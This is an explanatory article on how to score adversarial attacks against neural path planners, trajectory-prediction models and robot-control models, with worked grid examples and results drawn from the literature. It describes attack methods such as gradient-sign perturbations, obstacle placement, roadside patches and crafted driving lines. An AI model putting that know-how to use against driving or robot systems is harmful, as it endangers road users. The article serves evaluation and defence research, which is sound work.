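# Measuring the effect of adversarial attacks on paths, trajectories and plans

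## What is an adversarial attack on a path, and why is it hard to score?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change, usually a small one, to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model return a bad output. Most research on such attacks concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. But many models that control cars, robots and game characters return a path across a map, a forecast of where another car is about to go, or a long sequence of actions. Attackers can tamper with the inputs of these models too, but the effect is harder to measure. An attack on a classifier has worked if the label is now wrong. After an attack on a path, the new path can be slightly different, very different, worse, or just as good as before, and often nobody knows which path was correct.

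### The classifier case

The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), an image classifier labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3%. The two pictures look the same to a person. The altered one is called an adversarial input, or "adversarial example".

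The pattern was not random noise. For every pixel value, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would raise the model's error, and then pushed all the values by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

J is the model's error on the true label, the gradient ∇ₓ J measures how that error changes with each pixel value, and η is the pattern the attacker adds. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Changes this small are enough because their effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, they shift the output by ε·m·n, so the shift is greater for a larger image even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

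The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the most the attacker may change the input. The attacker can aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses this distinction in its taxonomy of attacks.

The budget also keeps the right answer fixed. A panda with slightly altered pixels is still a panda, so the old label can be used to score the new picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) states this assumption explicitly, describing the perturbations as "insufficient to change the true class". The assumption is safe for images and small budgets.

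Under that assumption, scoring is a matter of counting. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 classifiers trained to resist attack. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Defending classifiers against such attacks is still largely unsolved, as *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out, but everybody agrees on what a solution would be. *Position* is mainly about language models, which produce free-form text, so judging whether an attack succeeded is partly subjective. Paths fall between these two cases, because a path is a list of numbers that can be measured as exactly as one likes, but it is hard to know which measurement matters.

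### Outputs with many parts

A path is a structured output, meaning one whose parts depend on or constrain one another, because each step has to begin where the last one ended. The term comes from work on language and images. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) attacked models for recognising speech, labelling the regions of a picture, and locating the joints of a human body. They scored these attacks by degree, using measures such as the share of words that came out wrong or the share of joints that the model placed close enough to their true positions. In one example, the share of correct joints fell from 81.25% to zero after 55 rounds of adjusting the picture. Yet *Houdini* notes that the wrong poses still looked plausible overall, with left and right limbs swapped or joints a little off, so a casual viewer might accept a pose that scored zero.

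Three kinds of structured output come up again and again in attacks on moving systems.

A **planned path** is a route that a model proposes for the robot or vehicle it controls. Xiong and Jagannathan (2024), in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, give the usual definition: the planner takes a map, a start and a goal, and returns a sequence of states that runs from start to goal through free space at the lowest cost, such as length. The attacker changes the map. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, describe attacks that add obstacles, which left a trained agent unable to find its way. Xiong and Jagannathan study attacks that instead corrupt the training, so that a small object on the map later triggers behaviour planted in advance, but their terms for the results are useful for any attack on a planner. The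 attacker may want the path to reach a region, avoid it, or stay inside it, as when a robot is trapped in one corner from step 7 to step 20, which a class label can't describe.

A **predicted trajectory** is a forecast of someone else's movement. A trajectory, unlike a path, has a time attached to each position. In *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the recent positions of every nearby road user, and perhaps a map, and returns their predicted positions over the next few seconds. An attacker can change the forecast by driving a car nearby, without touching the victim's computer. *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a malicious driver who follows a natural-looking but carefully crafted line. The victim's model wrongly predicts that this car will cut in, and the victim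 brakes hard unnecessarily. The perturbation budget here is a limit, in metres, on how far the crafted line may stray from an ordinary one.

A **rollout** is the full sequence of states that results when a model's actions affect its next inputs. Chen and colleagues describe an early attack on a program that plays the video game Pong. The attacker altered every frame the program received, and the paddle stayed still at a moment when it should have moved down. A mistake like that also changes the next frame. The clean and attacked games are soon in different positions, so comparing them move by move no longer makes much sense.

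### Why a yes-or-no test fails

There is often no single correct path, trajectory or plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car turning across traffic without a signal to stop oncoming cars. It may wait, creep forward or go, depending on subtle cues, and more than one of these can be acceptable. Researchers usually have a recording of what a human driver did at that spot, but it shows one driver's choice on one occasion, so a model that returns something else hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

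Errors on paths also vary in degree, so a yes-or-no result requires a threshold. Li and colleagues count their attack as a success when the error exceeds a chosen value θ. By that rule, the attack made models mistake a vehicle's intended manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of attempts, while moving the vehicle's past track by less than 0.45 m. These rates are worrying, but they depend on the threshold as well as the models, because a higher θ would give the same rate or a lower one for the same attacked outputs.

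The effect of a prediction error also depends on its direction. Jiao and colleagues note that on local roads in the US a car needs to drift only about 0.3 m sideways to enter the next lane. An error of the same size along the lane would rarely matter. When they attacked LaneGCN, a trajectory-prediction model, to push its forecasts sideways, the average sideways error rose from roughly zero to 1.58 m. An attack aimed along the road moved the average error in that direction from −0.25 m to 3.33 m. The second attack caused the larger average error, but it isn't obviously more dangerous, because a forecast that wrongly puts a car in your lane may matter more than one that puts it a few metres too far ahead in its own.

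The most awkward difficulty is that changing the input may change the right answer. The small budget ruled this out for the pandas, but a small change to a sentence can alter its grammar. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of changing one word of "I am a writer" to get "I fire a writer", which changes the correct analysis of the sentence. If the model then returned the new analysis, the attack would have achieved nothing, because the model would be correct.

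Route planning has this problem in a pure form. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked models that solve the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the cheapest round trip through a set of places. Add a place, and the best trip has to change in order to include it. The difference from the classifier case comes down to one symbol. Write x for the clean input, x̃ for the changed one, f for the model and ℓ for a measure of how wrong an output is. Then the attacker looks for the x̃ within the budget that maximises

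- ℓ(f(x̃), y) for a classifier, where y is the label of the original input;
- ℓ(f(x̃), ỹ) for a route planner, where ỹ is the best route for the changed input.

Finding ỹ can take a great deal of computation for large problems, and there may be several equally good ỹ. Shrinking the attack budget doesn't help as it did with images, because adding even one place creates a new problem with its own best route. Evaluators therefore have to choose what to compare the attacked output with, if not the old answer.

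The same doubt applies to trajectory prediction, though it is less obvious there. A driver who has swerved a little may be about to do something new, in which case the changed forecast is correct. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) chose its attack method partly for this reason, since no other available method produced realistic attacks while keeping the attacking vehicle's original behaviour.

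### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Even with a sensible measure, a tester has to decide whether the model's outputs should affect its later inputs. In open-loop evaluation, the model receives recorded inputs regardless of what it outputs, and the tester scores each output on its own, commonly by its distance from what the human driver did. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulated car follows the planned trajectory for a moment, and the model's next input shows the road from the car's new position, so the test produces a rollout.

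Open-loop tests are quick and repeatable, whereas a closed-loop test can take hours per model and give different results from run to run. But a good open-loop score may be a poor guide to how the car drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven driving models that had been tested both ways. UniAD had the smallest distance from the human trajectories, 0.73, but the second-worst closed-loop driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had a distance of 0.92 and the best driving score, 65.89. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller distances always went with better driving, and the result is far from statistically significant. (The seven pairs in the paper's table give a correlation of about −0.14, which is even weaker.) Because the sample is only seven models, this is better evidence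 that distance can mislead than that it always does.

Open-loop testing itself may not be to blame. Wang and colleagues also looked at an open-loop score that checks whether the planned trajectory would cause a collision, leave the drivable area or make progress, without letting the car act on the model's outputs. Across eight models, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving.

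Nobody was attacking these models, so the figures don't show how either score behaves under attack. But Wang and colleagues suggest that a "snowball effect" causes the remaining gap, and the same effect could make open-loop scores of attacks misleading. A small deviation puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar place, the next output is a bit worse, and the errors compound. A large error, on the other hand, may do no harm if the model gets a clean input a moment later and corrects itself. Only a closed-loop test can distinguish these cases, but its results also depend, as Guan and colleagues point out, on the simulator's physics and on the controller that turns a trajectory into steering and braking.

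### A small example on a grid

A toy example makes it easier to keep these problems separate. A robot on a square grid must get from (0,0) to (6,0). It can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and it may move diagonally past the corner of a blocked cell. A straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step has length 1.41. With no cells blocked, the planner returns the straight line from start to goal, which is the clean output.

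The attacker's budget is one obstacle, and the attacker puts it at (3,0), in the middle of the line. Depending on the planner, the attacked output might be any of these:

| Output | Cells in order | Did the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0), (4,0), (5,0), (6,0) | – |
| Detour | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,1), (4,0), (5,0), (6,0) | Yes |
| Fork | (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,2), (5,1), (6,0) | Yes |
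| Stopped path | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) | Yes |

If we score these paths as we would a classifier's output, by whether the attack changed it, every attack succeeds. The detour goes around the obstacle and straight back to the line, as any sensible planner would. The fork leaves the line at the first step and rejoins it only at the goal. The stopped path never reaches the goal. Someone waiting for the robot at (6,0) cares most about the last failure, but this score doesn't distinguish it from the other changes.

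The same test gives an even worse result if a planner overlooks the new obstacle and returns the straight line again. Its robot drives into the obstacle at (3,0), but because the planner's output hasn't changed, it is the only planner that withstood the attack by this test.

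## What should the attacked output be compared with?

The planner that drove into the obstacle passed the last test because the test compared its path with the one it had returned before the attack. Another comparison would have failed it. Researchers compare attacked outputs with four different things, or references:

- the clean output, which the model returned for the original input
- a recording of what a real driver or vehicle did
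- the best answer to the changed input
- the output the attacker was hoping for

On the grid, these give conflicting verdicts. Suppose the attacker puts the obstacle at (3,0) in order to lure the robot through (3,3).

| Attacked output | Same as the clean output? | A shortest path on the new map? | Attacker's target met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, through the obstacle | Yes | No | No |
| Detour | No | Yes | No |
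| Fork | No | No | Yes |
| Stopped path | No | No | No |

The table has no separate column for the recording. Someone driving this route before the obstacle appeared would presumably have gone straight, so comparing the attacked output with the recording would give the same results as comparing it with the clean output.

### The clean output

The clean output is the easiest reference to get, since the tester only has to run the model twice, once with the attack and once without, and doesn't need to know the right answer. The distance between the two outputs shows how sensitive the model is to the attack, but not whether the attack made the output worse.

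A short proof shows how the two are related. Write c for the clean output, a for the attacked output, y for the true trajectory and d for the distance between two trajectories, such as the average gap between them over all time steps. Going from a to y by way of c can't be shorter than going directly, which mathematicians call the triangle inequality:

d(a, y) ≤ d(a, c) + d(c, y)

Subtracting d(c, y) from both sides gives

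d(a, y) − d(c, y) ≤ d(a, c)

The left side is the increase in error. Swapping a and c in the argument gives the same limit on a decrease, so the error cannot change by more than the distance between the clean and attacked outputs.

An attack can change a forecast's error by much less than it moves the forecast. Suppose the clean forecast is 2 m to the left of where a car really goes, and the attacked forecast is 2 m to the right. The error is 2 m both times, so comparing errors shows no effect, even though the attack moved the forecast by 4 m.

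If an attack barely moves the output, it can't have changed the error much, and a tester can establish this without knowing the ground truth. A large movement may change the error a lot or hardly at all. The choice between the clean output and the ground truth as the reference matters most for inaccurate models, because if the clean output was exactly right, the distance the output moved equals its new error.

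The proof assumes that d is a metric and that the right answer stays the same. Squared error is not a metric. If the truth is 0, the clean output is 1 and the attacked output is 2, the squared error rises by 3 (from 1 to 4), but the squared distance between the outputs is only 1. The second condition fails for the planner that overlooked the obstacle. Its path didn't move, but it went from right to wrong because the obstacle changed the right answer. If the new right answer is ỹ, the error can grow by as much as d(a, c) + d(y, ỹ).

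Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, used the clean output as the reference for whole drives. They added dirty-looking patches or extra painted lines to the road to attack four models that find lane markings in camera images, and simulated a car that steered by the detected lanes. An attack succeeded if, within 2.5 seconds, the car was more than 0.735 m to the side of its position in a simulated drive without the attack. A car in the middle of a 3.6 m lane touches the line when it moves that far sideways. Sato and Chen also had recordings of a human driving the same roads, but the human didn't always keep to the middle of the lane, so they thought the unattacked simulation was a more precise reference.

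Sato and Chen used the human recordings to check the reference itself. Their "benign failure rate" is the share of unattacked drives that strayed more than 0.735 m from the human's course. It ought to be zero, but it was 5% for the best of the four models and 20%, 25% and 30% for the others. They attribute these failures to inaccuracies in the simulated car's motion and to unsteady human driving, among other things.

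These failures make some of the attack results hard to interpret. Suppose an unattacked drive is 0.8 m to the left of the human's course and an attack pushes the car 0.9 m to the right. The attack counts as a success, although the car is only 0.1 m from where the human drove. Subtracting the benign failure rate from the attack success rate wouldn't correct for this, because benign failures are measured from the human's course and attack successes from the unattacked drive. But benign failures can't account for most of what Sato and Chen found. By the looser of their two success rules, the strongest attack succeeded in 78% to 98% of attempts, depending on the model.

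### A recorded future

Studies of attacks on trajectory prediction usually compare the forecast with a recording of where the other car went in the next few seconds. For example, *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports that its attack raised prediction errors by more than 50%. The recording doesn't depend on the model, so a larger error against it means the forecast has got worse, provided that the recording is still the right answer.

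When an attacked output is compared with a recording, its error is hard to interpret without the model's error on clean inputs. In *LMR*, Schmidt, Monninger and colleagues (2023) tested three prediction models without attacking them. By the usual rule, a forecast is a miss if its last position is more than 2 m from the recorded one. LaneGCN was the best of the three, but its most confident six-second forecast still missed 71% of the time. When it could make six forecasts and only the best one counted, it missed 26% of the time. If an attack made LaneGCN miss 75% of the time, that would be an increase of only 4 percentage points by the first measure, but 49 by the second.

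The bigger worry, which Cao and colleagues share, is that changing the past may change the future, making the recording obsolete. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who plans to turn left and wants an oncoming automated car to predict otherwise. The attack may alter the driver's approach so much that the left turn is no longer physically possible. The model then correctly predicts no left turn, but this counts as a large error when compared with the recording.

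Schumann and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator. Their target was Trajectron++, a widely used prediction model, which had to forecast the next 1.2 seconds. These were its average errors against the recorded future:

- 0.115 m with no attack
- 1.030 m when the attack altered the car's past acceleration and steering
- 0.250 m when the attack also had to leave the car a drivable future close to the recorded path

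The extra requirement removed about 85% of the increase in error. Some of that reduction came from giving the attacker fewer options, so not all of the 85% was spurious. But a study that reported only the 1.030 m figure would have included errors measured against futures that the altered car could not have driven.

A very large effect can be a sign that the attacked input was physically impossible. An older method, which moves the recorded positions directly, produced an average error of 4.045 m. But the altered tracks required average accelerations above 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity, and turns with a radius of less than 5 cm.

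### The best answer to the changed input

When an attack changes the correct answer, we can compute the new one and compare the attacked output with that. This is easy on a small grid, where an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds the answer immediately.

The detour around (3,0) is one of 18 equally short, correct paths, because the robot can pass the obstacle on either side and can leave and rejoin the line at different cells. A tester who measured the distance to one of these paths would penalise a planner for choosing any of the other 17. Comparing the paths' costs is better, since all 18 have the same cost.

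Larger problems can be too hard to solve again after every change, so Geisler and colleagues allowed the attacker only changes whose effect on the correct answer they could work out in advance. They call such a set of changes "sound".

For the travelling salesperson problem, they start from a set of places whose best round trip they already have, and add a place Z. Write ω for the distance between two places. Inserting Z between neighbours P and Q on the trip adds

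ω(P, Z) + ω(Z, Q) − ω(P, Q)

If this is less than the extra distance for every other pair of places, whether or not they are neighbours on the trip, then the new best trip is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. Removing Z from any round trip that includes it leaves a round trip of the old places, which is at least as long as the old best trip. Putting Z back adds at least as much distance as inserting it between P and Q would, so no trip can be shorter than the old best trip with Z inserted there.

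For example, the best trip through the four corners of a square with sides of 10 is the perimeter, of length 40. If Z is 1 unit below the middle of the bottom side, inserting it between the two bottom corners adds about 0.2, while inserting it between any other pair adds at least 3. The new best trip is therefore about 40.2 long, and there is no need to solve the problem again.

Geisler and colleagues attacked the ConvTSP model by adding five such places to problems with 20. Its trips became more than 2% longer than the best ones. That gap matters because a simple rule of thumb with no learning comes within 2.3% of the best trip on unaltered problems. It was hard to search directly for the longest trip, so the attack searched for places that would make the model's trip as different as possible from the best one. The 2% figure may therefore understate what an attacker could do.

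They did the same for logical formulas. NeuroSAT is a model that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one true term. If the tester knows one choice that works, the attacker can add or remove terms and the formula stays satisfiable, as long as every clause keeps a term that this choice makes true. On a mixture of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas with 10 to 40 variables, such attacks cut NeuroSAT's accuracy from 89.1% to 50.0%.

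These are probably the cleanest results in this section, because the right answer is certain. However, the tests cover only changes with a predictable effect, and a real attacker could use others. The method also seems hard to apply to traffic, where nobody can prove what the best response to a swerving car would have been.

### The attacker's target

In a targeted attack, the natural reference is the output that the attacker wanted. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on robots. The attacker writes down a sequence of actions a* and designs a patch, a printed pattern placed in view of the robot's camera, to minimise

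the average over camera images of Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ(yᵢ, aᵢ*)

Here yᵢ is one component of the model's output, such as the movement along one axis. Lᵢ measures how far yᵢ is from the value the attacker chose for it, and wᵢ is the weight the attacker gives that component.

A small distance between the attacked output and the attacker's target is evidence of control, which comparisons with the other references don't provide. Control matters because an attacker who can place a forecast in a chosen lane can plan around it, which is harder when the forecast moves 3 m in an unpredictable direction. But the clean output's distance to the target should also be reported, because an attacked output 1 m from the target is evidence of control if the clean output was 10 m away, but not if it was already 1 m away.

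An attack that misses its target can still do harm. The stopped path missed (3,3), but the robot never reached its destination. Schumann and colleagues note that targeted attacks on trajectory prediction often allow a narrower range of outcomes than other attacks. A model can therefore look safe when only hits on the target are counted, yet still be easy to disrupt.

### When nobody has the right answer

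Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever tells the tester whether an output is correct, and the problem is the lack of one. *DeepTest* (2017), an early work on testing the neural networks that steer cars, points out that nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every possible picture of a road. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still calls the oracle problem a major bottleneck.

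One way around it is to check how two outputs relate to each other instead of checking either one alone. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates it with the sine function. You may not know the sine of 1.7, but you do know that sin(−1.7) must equal −sin(1.7), so a program that breaks this rule has a bug. In general, for a program p, a change to the input f and a matching change to the output g, the rule is

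p(f(x)) = g(p(x)) for every input x

Path planning has several rules like this. If the obstacle is at (3,3) instead of (3,0), the straight line from start to goal is still the shortest path, so a good planner should return it again. Another rule, which holds on every map, is that adding an obstacle can't make the shortest path shorter. If a planner returns a shorter path after an obstacle is added, then either its first path wasn't the shortest or its second passes through an obstacle. The tester can detect this error without knowing the shortest path on either map.

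*MarMot* (2023) warns that passing such a check is weak evidence that a planner is correct. A planner that ignores every obstacle would pass the (3,3) test perfectly. But *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) argues that the rules can find faults without being complete or perfect. Writing them by hand is slow, and *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to extract them from traffic rules.

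*DeepTest* assumes that a car's steering shouldn't change much when the weather does. A strict limit on that change produces false alarms, since small corrections are normal, and a loose one misses real faults. *DeepTest* allows the steering to vary by about as much as the model's ordinary errors on the original images.

*Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to route choice and checked how often it was right. The study tested Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, in simulation. The program started from a scene in which Apollo drove the best path, then added traffic cones or vehicles only where they were unlikely to affect that path. It flagged a fault if Apollo then took a clearly different path.

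To decide what was clearly different, the program divided the map into 2 m cells and computed

overlap = (cells that both paths use) ÷ (cells that either path uses)

It flagged a route if the overlap was 0.6 or less. That rule would not flag the detour in the grid example, which has an overlap of 6/8 = 0.75 with the clean path, but it would flag the fork, which has an overlap of 2/12 = 0.17.

Over six road situations, the program flagged an average of 63.9 scenes per round of testing. Cheng and colleagues judged the flagged routes themselves and agreed unanimously that the new route was worse in 38.7 of them (61%). The rate varied widely. They confirmed every flagged scene in simple lane following, but only 1.1 out of 5.8 in another situation. One dissenting vote was enough to reject a scene, so the remaining 39% aren't all false alarms, but some surely are, because a person might consider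 the new route just as good. Cheng and colleagues also replayed the original path in the altered scenes and found that the car could still complete it 97.9% of the time. This shows that the old path was usually still open, but not that it was still the best one.

### Separating the attack from ordinary variation

All these comparisons assume that the attack caused the difference, but often the model would have returned something different without it. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that 43.6% of benchmark test scenarios in two popular driving simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive, were flaky, meaning that their results could change even when the test stayed the same. Amini, Naseri and Nejati had already found, in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), that up to 74% of tests were flaky in some set-ups, as Valle, Ali and Arrieta report in *Delta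 Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026).

Part of the variation comes from the models. GR00T N1.7, a robot-control model that Valle and colleagues tested, produces its actions from random noise, so two runs from the same starting position can end differently. The usual remedy is to give the clean run and the attacked run the same random seed, the number that determines which random values the computer draws, so that both start from the same noise.

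Using the same seed doesn't remove all variation between runs. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated one driving simulation 30 times with identical settings, and the results varied even without simulated sensor noise. They varied partly because parts of the software ran at slightly different speeds each time, and partly because of the method the controller used to calculate its next move. In CARLA, pedestrians move randomly even when the seed is the same, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). Shared seeds can also lose their effect partway through a run, because if an attack delays a car by a second, the next random number may be used for a different event.

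Testers therefore need to repeat the clean run as well as the attacked one. The distance between the attacked and clean outputs must at least exceed the distance between two clean runs. Averaging the distance between clean runs over more runs won't bring it to zero, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out.

A second control is a random change of the same size as the attack, which shows whether the attack's design achieved anything that random noise would not. In Geisler and colleagues' experiment with formulas, random changes that used the whole budget reduced NeuroSAT's accuracy from 89.1% to 86.4%, while the attack reduced it to 50.0%, so nearly all the damage came from the choice of changes. The difference was smaller for Apollo. Cheng and colleagues confirmed 38.7 bad routes with the guided search and 20.9, more than half as many, when they added cones and vehicles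 at random within the same limits.

The most thorough set of controls is in *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which attacked OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. In simulation, the robot completed 91% of a set of long tasks without a patch, 9% with an adversarial patch in its camera images, and 80% with a patch of the same size but random content. Covering part of the picture therefore lowered the completion rate by 11 percentage points, and the adversarial pattern lowered it by another 71.

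Wu and colleagues then asked whether the attack did lasting damage. They removed the patch after a while, let the robot continue, and counted how often it still finished the task. A lower rate might only mean that the attack had caused large errors, so they added two controls that disturbed the robot's movements directly, by the same amount as the attack had. One pushed them in a new random direction each time, and the other kept to a single random direction throughout an episode. These were the completion rates after the disturbance had lasted about two seconds:

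| Before the robot continued undisturbed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% |
| Random patch | 95.7% |
| Equal errors, changing direction | 89.9% |
| Equal errors, one direction | 87.0% |
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% |

The attack left the robot in a much worse position than other errors of the same size did. There were only 69 matched episodes, but the gap between the last two rows is about 51 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 38 to 62. Wu and colleagues don't know why the adversarial errors were so much worse.

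A comparison this fine depends on resuming each run from exactly the right state, but the simulator's standard save function omitted some values, including the gripper's internal command and some settings that fixed where objects stood. A resumed run could therefore drift away from the original even without an attack. Wu and colleagues saved the missing values too, and used a saved state only if replaying it reproduced the original actions and outcome.

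An example with invented numbers shows how these controls change how we interpret a result. Someone tests a driving model with five random seeds. For each seed, they do a clean run and then three more runs: a second clean run, a run with random noise, and a run with an attack of the same size as the noise. For each of these three, they measure how far the car ends up from the first clean run.

| Seed | Clean run repeated | Random noise | Attack |
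|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 1.6 m |
| 2 | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.9 m |
| 3 | 0.5 m | 0.6 m | 2.1 m |
| 4 | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 5 | 0.2 m | 0.7 m | 1.5 m |
| Average | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 1.3 m |

Without the controls, the tester would report that the attack moved the car by 1.3 m. But the car moves 0.3 m when nobody does anything, and 0.5 m when the input contains meaningless noise. The attacker's design added about 0.8 m. (This is rough bookkeeping, because movements in different directions don't simply add up.)

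The controls matter even more for success rates. The attack succeeds with four of five seeds (80%) whether success means moving the car by more than 0.45 m or by more than 0.8 m. At the 0.45 m threshold, however, random noise also counts as a success 60% of the time and a repeated clean run 20% of the time, while neither ever does at 0.8 m.

The random control should also get as many tries as the attacker. Someone who tests 100 candidate patches and reports the worst result has to compare it with the worst result from 100 random patches, not with their average. If results vary between runs of the same patch, the worst result was probably partly due to luck, so the tester should rerun that patch with new seeds before reporting its effect.

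## Does the path still reach its goal, and at what extra cost?

Testers can check whether an attacked path still reaches its goal without a collision, and at what cost, however far the attack has moved it. But the first researchers to attack neural planners compared the paths from before and after the attack by eye and decided whether they differed.

*A Training-based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2018) replaced this with a program that sorts the results into classes. The target was the Value Iteration Network (VIN), a neural network that plans routes on grid maps. It learns to give each cell a reward, high near the goal and low near obstacles. It then repeatedly updates each cell's value from those of its neighbours, so that high values spread outwards from the goal and the robot can reach it by moving towards higher values. Because the network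 learns the rewards from examples, its path can be wrong even though it receives the whole map.

### Four classes of attacked path

The study used 5,000 pairs of maps. Each map was a grid of 28 × 28 cells with random obstacles, a random start and a random goal, and the second map in each pair had one extra obstacle. Wang and colleagues ran the planner on both maps and defined four possible results:

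| Class | Definition | Pairs | Share | Successful attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreached | The two paths end in different cells | 1,632 | 32.6% | Yes |
| Fork | Where the paths differ, the largest gap is more than four cells both horizontally and vertically | 204 | 4.1% | Yes |
| Detour | Where the paths differ, the largest gap is at most four cells in both directions | 1,076 | 21.5% | No |
| Unchanged | The two paths are identical | 2,088 | 41.8% | No |

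The horizontal gap is the distance between the two paths in a row that both cross, and the vertical gap is the same distance in a column. The four-cell limit is meant for maps of this size and should be higher on larger ones.

The attack success rate depends heavily on which classes count as successes. It is 32.6% if only unreached paths count, 36.7% under the study's own rule, and 58.2% if detours count too. The limit on the gap determines how 1,280 of the pairs divide into forks and detours, so a different limit could have put the rate under the study's rule almost anywhere between 32.6% and 58.2%.

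The program compares coordinates to find paths that don't reach the goal and paths that haven't changed. For the other pairs, it draws both paths in different colours on a blank map and gives the picture to a classifier, which the researchers had trained on pictures they labelled themselves. The best classifier was right 97% of the time. The program processed 100 pairs in 0.22 seconds, while doing this by eye took about 300 seconds.

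The classifier's speed is useful, but its 97% accuracy applies only to choosing between fork and detour. Since 1,076 of those 1,280 pairs were detours, a program that always answered "detour" would be right 84% of the time. Two neural networks in the study did worse than this, at 76% and 68%. Because the classifier learned from human labels, it automates the old judgement by eye without making it sounder.

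### Problems with the definitions

Some pairs of paths are neither a "fork" nor a "detour". For example, two paths that are six cells apart vertically but only two horizontally are too close horizontally to be a fork and too far apart vertically to be a detour.

The fork in the grid example has this problem. If the limit scales with the map, it is one cell on a map seven cells wide. The fork rises three cells above the straight line, well over the limit. But the two paths share no row after they separate, so there is no horizontal gap to measure, and the path doesn't meet the definition of a fork. The same happens whenever the clean output is a straight horizontal or vertical line. Wang and colleagues could still classify all 5,000 pairs because people had sorted the difficult ones by eye.

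The test for unreached paths has a different flaw. It compares the ends of the two paths with each other, not with the goal, so it works only if the clean path reached the goal. If the planner failed on the original map and the extra obstacle happened to steer it to the goal, the end points would differ and the attack would count as a success, even though it helped the robot. Wang and colleagues don't report how many clean paths reached the goal. Comparing the end of each path with the goal, and reporting separately the maps on which the planner had already failed, would fix this.

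These prior failures can be common. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, attacked a model that draws a road map from a car's camera images. They used simulated flashlights and printed patches beside the road to make the model draw a straight road edge where the road really forked. Their "unreachable goal rate" is the share of scenes in which the car's planner could not find a valid trajectory to at least one of its goals. These were the results in 100 scenes:

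| Condition | Flashlight | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27% | 27% |
| Random search for a position | 34% | 33% |
| Full attack | 44% | 44% |

The paper's abstract claims that the attacks "render up to 44% of targeted routes unreachable". But the planner failed in 27% of scenes with no attack, so the attack added 17 percentage points. A random search with the same number of tries added 6 or 7 points. The 17 points are a net figure, because the attack may also have opened routes in a few scenes where the planner had failed before. A count of the scenes that changed in each direction would show whether it did.

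### Was there still a route?

A path that stops short is the planner's fault only if a route to the goal still existed. Suppose the only route is a corridor one cell wide, and the attacker blocks it. A planner that then reports "no path" is correct, but the rules of Wang and colleagues would count this as an unreached path and therefore a successful attack. Blocking the corridor would have stopped any robot, so the result is not evidence of a weakness in the neural network.

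This probably didn't distort their own counts much. Their rules for placing obstacles give every cell on the clean path a score of zero, so the new obstacle went beside the path. Any clean path that reached the goal was therefore still open. The planner could have kept that path, but it changed course in 58.2% of the pairs. Other attacks do block the path, and their evaluators need to check whether another path to the goal exists.

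On a grid, an exact search such as A* can do this. A* explores the map cell by cell. It always continues from the cell with the lowest sum of two numbers, the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. As long as the estimate is never too high, the first complete route it settles on is a shortest one. If it runs out of cells to explore, there is no route. A map of 28 × 28 has only 784 cells, so the search takes a fraction of a second. Running it on the changed map separates four cases:

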